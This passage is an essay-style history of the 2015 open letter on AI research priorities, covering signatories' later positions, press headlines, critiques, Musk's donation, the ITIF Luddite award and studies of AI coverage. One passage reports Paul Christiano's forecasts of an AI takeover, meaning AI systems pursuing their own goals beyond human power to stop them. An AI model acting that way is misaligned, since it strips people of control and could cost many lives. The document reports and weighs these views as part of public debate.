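The disagreements continued after 2015. In 2017, FLI brought Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, LeCun and Etzioni together at Asilomar in California, a meeting The New York Times (2018) described in an article about the feud over AI's dangers. Later in 2017, Musk warned US state governors about AI, and the AI professor Toby Walsh, another 2015 signatory, called his remarks "alarmist". In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, Walsh said he had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom expected human-level machines to take at least another 50 years. He was not too worried about superintelligence, partly because a "healthy research community" was already working on how to make it safe, the kind of research the 2015 letter had requested.

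Some signatories who had sounded relaxed later endorsed a much stronger warning, the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Selman, Horvitz and Norvig all signed it, as did Hassabis and Sutskever. Selman could have signed it without changing his mind about how an intelligence explosion would work.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, often called the "godfathers" of modern AI, disagreed about its dangers. Fortune (2023) counted two of them, Hinton and Bengio, among those who saw the technology as a possible cause of humanity's downfall. Both signed the 2023 extinction statement and FLI's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and Bengio also signed the 2023 pause letter. LeCun signed neither 2023 statement and publicly dismissed fears that machines would take over. In November 2026, at the Toronto lectures named after him, Hinton warned that superintelligence was closer than expected and that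 people did not know how to control it (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Huang and DeepMind's founders have also disagreed about how far AI has come. In September 2026 Huang cited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when he declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, had arrived. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, Legg thought this was premature, kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and warned that capabilities must not get ahead of safety.

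At about the same time, DeepMind launched an institute to study the effects of AGI on society, policy and human well-being. Its three leaders, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, had all signed the 2015 letter.

A proposal that same month went well beyond the letter. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow improvements in its models' capabilities. He feared that AI systems might improve themselves faster than companies could learn to control them. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI both backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Musk, who by then ran a leading AI company, had in 2015 supported research to accompany faster progress rather than a slowdown.

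Hassabis said the "direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Legg called the idea worth considering. But in an October interview with The Wall Street Journal, Hassabis opposed regulating something that people did not yet understand, even though he predicted AGI within two or three years. He thought bad regulation would do more harm than too little. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, also reports that he thinks curing major diseases, one of the hopes in the 2015 letter, would be the best way to win public acceptance of AI.

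Christiano has gone furthest in warning of near-term danger. He signed as a graduate student, then led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 he ran the Alignment Research Center and had joined OpenAI's board. He opened that month's Hinton Lectures by saying there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) recounts in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people as powerless to stop them as one person facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

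He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. The two figures are compatible because such a system could exist without taking over. If both are conditional on no slowdown, they imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover that year if someone builds such a system.

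Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies then couldn't slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also thought that no existing method, by itself, had more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence.

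## How did the press report it, and was it a warning?

The letter's only request was for more research, and few headlines mentioned it. The Guardian's did, with "Experts including Elon Musk call for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'", and The Independent's was similar. Other headlines focused on the danger. The Financial Times wrote that scientists and investors "warn on AI", New Scientist described a letter "detailing AI danger", The Telegraph reported a call for "caution", and Wired wrote that AI "really worries the world's brightest minds". All six stories were published between 12 and 16 January 2015.

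CNET went further, as did the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*. The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) was calmer, as was The Verge's article, which also appears as Techyes' *Elon Musk and scientists agree*. Three more titles use "warn" or "warning": TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI* (2015), World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, which ran on the science blog io9.

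| Outlet | Date | Headline | First people named in the text | Tone of headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 12 January | Experts pledge to rein in AI research | Hawking, Musk | Alarming |
| CNET (Statt) | 12 January | Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines | Nobody by name | Alarming |
| The Register | 12 January | Hawking and friends: Artificial Intelligence "must do what we want it to do" | Hawking, Musk | Joking |
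| AFP | 12 January | Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus | Hawking, Tallinn, Musk | Mild |
| World Book | 13 January | Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks | Musk, Hawking | Warning |
| University of Washington | 14 January | UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for "robust, beneficial" artificial intelligence | Calo, Weld | Mild |
| TechCentral.ie | 15 January | Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI | Hawking, Musk | Warning |
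| io9 (Gizmodo) | Mid-January | Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks | Hawking, Musk | Warning |
| The Verge (Techyes) | January | Elon Musk and scientists agree: we need to make sure AI helps humanity | Hawking, Musk | Mild |

Seven of these nine stories mention Hawking and Musk at or near the top. The University of Washington led with its own staff. CNET led with DeepMind's co-founders, MIT professors and experts at IBM and Microsoft, which gave readers a better idea than most of the stories did of who had signed, but its headline was one of the most misleading.

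The io9 writer, who had signed the letter, told readers that the signatories were "not calling for a ban" and wanted "responsible oversight", though the letter does not mention oversight. An editor may have written his headline, but a well-informed supporter could also have read the letter as a warning.

Photographs added to the effect. AFP's mild story ran with a picture of a humanoid robot. CNET seems to have used one of an ape-like robot on four legs, with a caption that End of the Age's *And just how do you stop every government or scientist* (2015) reprints. According to the caption, the robot might be useful on the Moon or might be "a stepping stone toward humanity's destruction". The picture was relevant to the letter, which lists "legged locomotion" as one of six successes.

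### How the BBC's story became a warning

The BBC's headline about reining in AI research reverses the letter's request. The letter recommends expanding one kind of research and doesn't recommend restraining any. Nothing in the BBC's story supports the headline either.

The rest of the alarm comes from Hawking. The caption to a video of him quotes his prediction that people "couldn't compete and would be superseded", and the story's fourth sentence repeats the point. The story then summarises the letter, mostly fairly, under the subheading "Rampant AI", and includes the hope of ending disease and poverty. The last three sentences cover Hawking's BBC interview of the previous month, in which he said that AI could end the human race and "would take off on its own". The story quotes 37 words from Hawking and 13 from the letter.

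The BBC did not misquote anyone, and it dated the interview to early December, so a careful reader could have distinguished Hawking's opinions from the letter's contents. But someone who read only the top and bottom of the page would have seen Hawking's fears in both places.

Toby Walsh, an early signatory, also began his account of the letter with Hawking, Musk and *Frankenstein*, but his article was calm. The World Economic Forum republished it as *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* Walsh wrote that a threatening AI was probably some way off, and that for the last 30 or 40 years AI researchers had been predicting success in another 30 or 40 years. He thought climate change was a more imminent danger.

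Some reporters also attributed to the letter concerns that came from the research priorities document attached to it. AFP listed indiscriminate weapons and the loss of control over AI among concerns "raised in the letter", and The Verge's subheading attributed to the letter a warning about "meaningful control". The mistake is understandable because the letter recommends the document, but it made the letter's four mild paragraphs sound much more specific about danger than they are.

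Other phrases came from neither text. CNET's Statt wrote that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress" so that AI does not escape human control. The letter contains no pledge and proposes no coordination. Three days later TechCentral.ie wrote that the letter argued for people to "safely and carefully coordinate" their work. On the technology forum Slashdot, hypnosec's *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines* summarised the letter as a call for AI that is robust and beneficial "while protecting mankind from machines". The words "robust and beneficial" are from the letter, but the rest almost certainly comes from CNET's headline.

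### Erik Sofge's objection

The journalist Erik Sofge attacked this coverage in Popular Science on 15 January. He called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and thought its title alone should have tempered readers' expectations. In his view, the CNET and BBC reporters had read a document online without interviewing anyone behind it. He blamed haste, but also suspected that they had avoided experts deliberately, because experts tend to undermine stories about the apocalypse. The reporters then added old quotations from Hawking and Musk, neither of them an AI researcher, which looked like context.

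Sofge did call the people involved. Selman, who wanted the letter to calm such fears, told him that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence". Krakovna was alarmed that journalists had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. Sofge concluded that reporters were missing the point and also "lying to you". The same day, malachiorion (2015), evidently Sofge himself, wrote in the Slashdot post *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* that reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose".

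Sofge was right about the text and the worst headlines, but his accusation of lying goes too far, since he had no evidence of what the reporters intended. CNET's first sentence puts a machine that could enslave people "decades away". The Register joked about enslavement in its subheading but called the letter "considerably more upbeat" than Hawking and Musk. The Financial Times, despite its headline, wrote that the letter carefully presented both good and bad effects. The Canadian broadcaster CBC interviewed Selman, and New Scientist interviewed Rossi, as Sofge thought other reporters should have done.

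Sofge was also selective in his sources. He wrote that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but he gave no figures. He relied mainly on Selman, one of the less worried organisers, and would have got a different impression from Russell.

### Musk's donation and the case for the press

On 15 January Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In a video about the gift he said, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." Sofge then added an update to his article, admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated "just how panicked" Musk was.

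Reporters had good reasons to look beyond the letter's four paragraphs. FLI described its purpose as "to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", and the University of Washington noted that FLI was then concentrating on the risks of human-level AI. The document attached to the letter ends with the possibility of losing control of superintelligences. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), Tegmark had said that the founders avoided the name "Existential Risk Institute" because they wanted "to emphasize the positive". If they chose the letter's tone for the same reason, a reporter who relied on its text alone would have missed some of their concern about existential risk.

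FLI's own publicity was also less restrained than the letter. Its announcement of Musk's gift, reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), quotes him praising "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", though the letter does not use the word "safety". The coverage may have alarmed Krakovna, but her institute still advertised it. Galef's announcement of the letter lists the BBC and CNET stories as sample coverage, alongside the *Popular Science* article attacking them, and *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) lists all three again.

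The letter was a warning in the broad sense that it gave notice that something could go wrong. It asks for research on avoiding "pitfalls", so "warn on AI" is a fair headline. But it does not warn of catastrophe, and the attached document mostly treats that possibility as a question for research. Hawking and Musk had given such warnings on other occasions and in their own names. Reporters could fairly mention those remarks and FLI's mission, but they were wrong when they presented the two men's fears, or a promise to restrain research, as the content of the letter.

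Headlines about the gift were more sensational than those about the letter. Besides the *Monitor*'s "robot uprising", they included Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015) and Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*. Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Musk joked about it too, tweeting that it was "all fun & games until someone loses an I".

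The money paid for ordinary research grants. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that anyone could apply, from universities, industry or elsewhere. CSER (2015) said that most of the funding would go to technical work on AI and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that by August FLI had chosen 37 teams and planned to award them $7 million, with the Open Philanthropy Project as a second funder. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control.

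### The Luddite award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think-tank in Washington, nominated ten candidates for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for obstructing innovation. The nominees included "alarmists, even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking" (ITIF, 2015). In the accompanying report, ITIF wrote that modern Luddites had replaced sledgehammers with "bad ideas" (ITIF, 2015).

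ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, thought that talk of an apocalypse would make the public and policymakers less willing to fund AI research, and that society would lose the benefits. He also considered the worry premature. Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quotes the ITIF report's claims that fully autonomous systems were "more like a century than a decade" away and that this "should not be debatable". That forecast looks less plausible now, given Hassabis's and Huang's statements about AGI in 2026.

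ITIF's press releases quote Musk's "summoning the demon" remark but do not mention the January letter. Journalists made that connection. Gizmodo Australia traced the complaint to FLI's letter, which it described as a warning that AI could become "an apocalyptic threat". Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) described a letter "warning of the dangers" of AI. Both articles also mentioned the hoped-for benefits, but by the end of the year these writers mainly remembered the warning.

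Three days after the nominations, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that the aim was to ensure that AI research continued, not to slow it. They wrote that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and control theory, had also thought superhuman machines could cause problems, and that calling them Luddites would make the word meaningless. They argued that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, so there was reason to begin even if the danger was distant. They added that accidents, such as the stock market's "Flash Crash", could damage the field more than discussion would.

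Their best evidence was that AI had attracted more investment than ever during two years of public argument about its risks, including a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded that month. Investment might have grown even faster without the alarm, but ITIF had predicted a funding shortage and there was none. They also claimed that "thousands of AI researchers" had endorsed the agenda in two open letters, the January one and FLI's summer letter against autonomous weapons. This point was weaker, because anyone could sign the January letter.

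The "alarmists" won in January 2016 with 27% of a public vote, where an even split would have given each candidate 10%. ITIF (2016) did not say how many people voted. Atkinson conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk.

### Studies of the coverage

We can't tell from individual headlines whether AI coverage as a whole became more fearful. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) tracked the tone of AI coverage in The New York Times from 1986 to mid-2016. From more than 3 million articles, they extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its optimism and marked any listed hopes or fears it expressed.

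Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years. The fear was still rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years, or about 3% of the paragraphs collected. Even that figure is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if one worker out of three noticed it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They accepted the errors because requiring two votes would have missed 41% of the genuine cases.

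Horvitz had signed the letter, and one of the 2015 articles the study quotes is about Musk's and Hawking's worries. But the study can't show what effect the letter had, because it groups articles by year and the sharp rise in AI coverage began in late 2009, more than five years before the letter.

Twitter data give a more precise date. Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) examined tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, an image that became popular "after the fourth quarter of 2014". Musk made his remark at MIT and Hawking gave his interview in that quarter, and the letter came eleven days after it ended. The timing suggests that the two men's remarks started the change, but a quarterly date is too imprecise to separate their effect from the letter's.

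Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, suggests why famous outsiders might have mattered more. He followed press statements from 2014 to 2018 by "expanding experts", people with authority in one field who comment on another, and traced their influence on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. AI specialists were largely absent from these debates. The January letter does not easily fit this account, because AI specialists organised much of it and signed it in large numbers, although most reporters still named Hawking and Musk first.

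None of these studies isolates the letter's effect. Daily counts of articles before and after 11 January would help, but Musk's donation came only four days after publication, and many stories about the letter quoted older remarks.

The change in 2015 was also small compared with what followed. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software that identifies what kind of situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, it finds a "warning" with the artists as speakers and the images as the topic. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch and linked AI more closely with danger. Ryazanov and colleagues also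 note that most earlier studies had found news about AI positive overall, but caution that sentiment studies such as Garvey and Maskal's (2020) often use methods that are hard to inspect.

Selman complained in 2015 that stories about superintelligence drew attention away from nearer problems. Hoes and Gilardi tested a similar idea in research reported in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), and found that talk of existential risk does not distract people from AI's immediate harms. By then the public had used chatbots for more than two years. Readers in 2015 had far less experience of AI and may have reacted differently.
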